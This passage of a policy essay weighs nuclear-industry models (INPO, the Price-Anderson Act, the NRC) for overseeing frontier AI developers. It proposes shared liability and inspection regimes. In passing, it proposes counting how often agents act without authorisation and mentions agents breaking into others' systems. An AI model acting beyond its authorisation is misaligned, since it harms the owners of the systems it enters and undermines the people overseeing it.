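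AI developers are also less likely than nuclear operators to suffer for each other's failures. After Three Mile Island, regulators and the public treated every reactor as suspect. But when the government took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June 2026, competitors could hope to gain its customers. OpenAI did have to delay its own public launch that month, so the government can make one company's trouble a problem for the whole industry. A catastrophe that killed people would probably affect all developers far more, but by then it would be too late for them to learn to police each other.

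A legislature could create shared fate earlier. Since 1975 the Price-Anderson Act has made all reactor owners contribute if one accident costs more than the responsible owner's insurance covers. The most they can owe is now roughly $160 million per reactor. If Congress made each of five frontier developers liable for up to $10 billion after a catastrophe at any one of them, victims could draw on up to $50 billion, and each developer would have a strong reason to care about the others' safety. The developers might also have a reason to help each other hide near misses, so the law would have to punish concealment heavily.

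Performance is the hardest condition to meet. A nuclear plant runs for decades, and inspectors can count its shutdowns each year and compare them with the previous year's. A frontier model may be out of date within months, and there is no agreed measure of how safe it is. Developers could start by counting how many times per million runs their agents do something they are not authorised to do. A company with better monitoring would find more violations and look worse, so inspectors would have to search samples of each company's records in the same way.

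Reliable plants also earned utilities more money, so safety was often profitable. This is partly true of AI, since customers do not want agents that break into other people's systems. But a developer that delays a risky release loses sales immediately.

AI has no equivalent of the NRC's power to close a plant. The voluntary White House Accord did not create such a power, but the three bills would. Nuclear regulation had existed for about 25 years when utilities founded INPO, so INPO's history offers little support for relying on an industry body to oversee AI until a regulator exists. INPO's reports on Peach Bottom were accurate for years, but operators there kept sleeping on duty until the NRC closed the plant.
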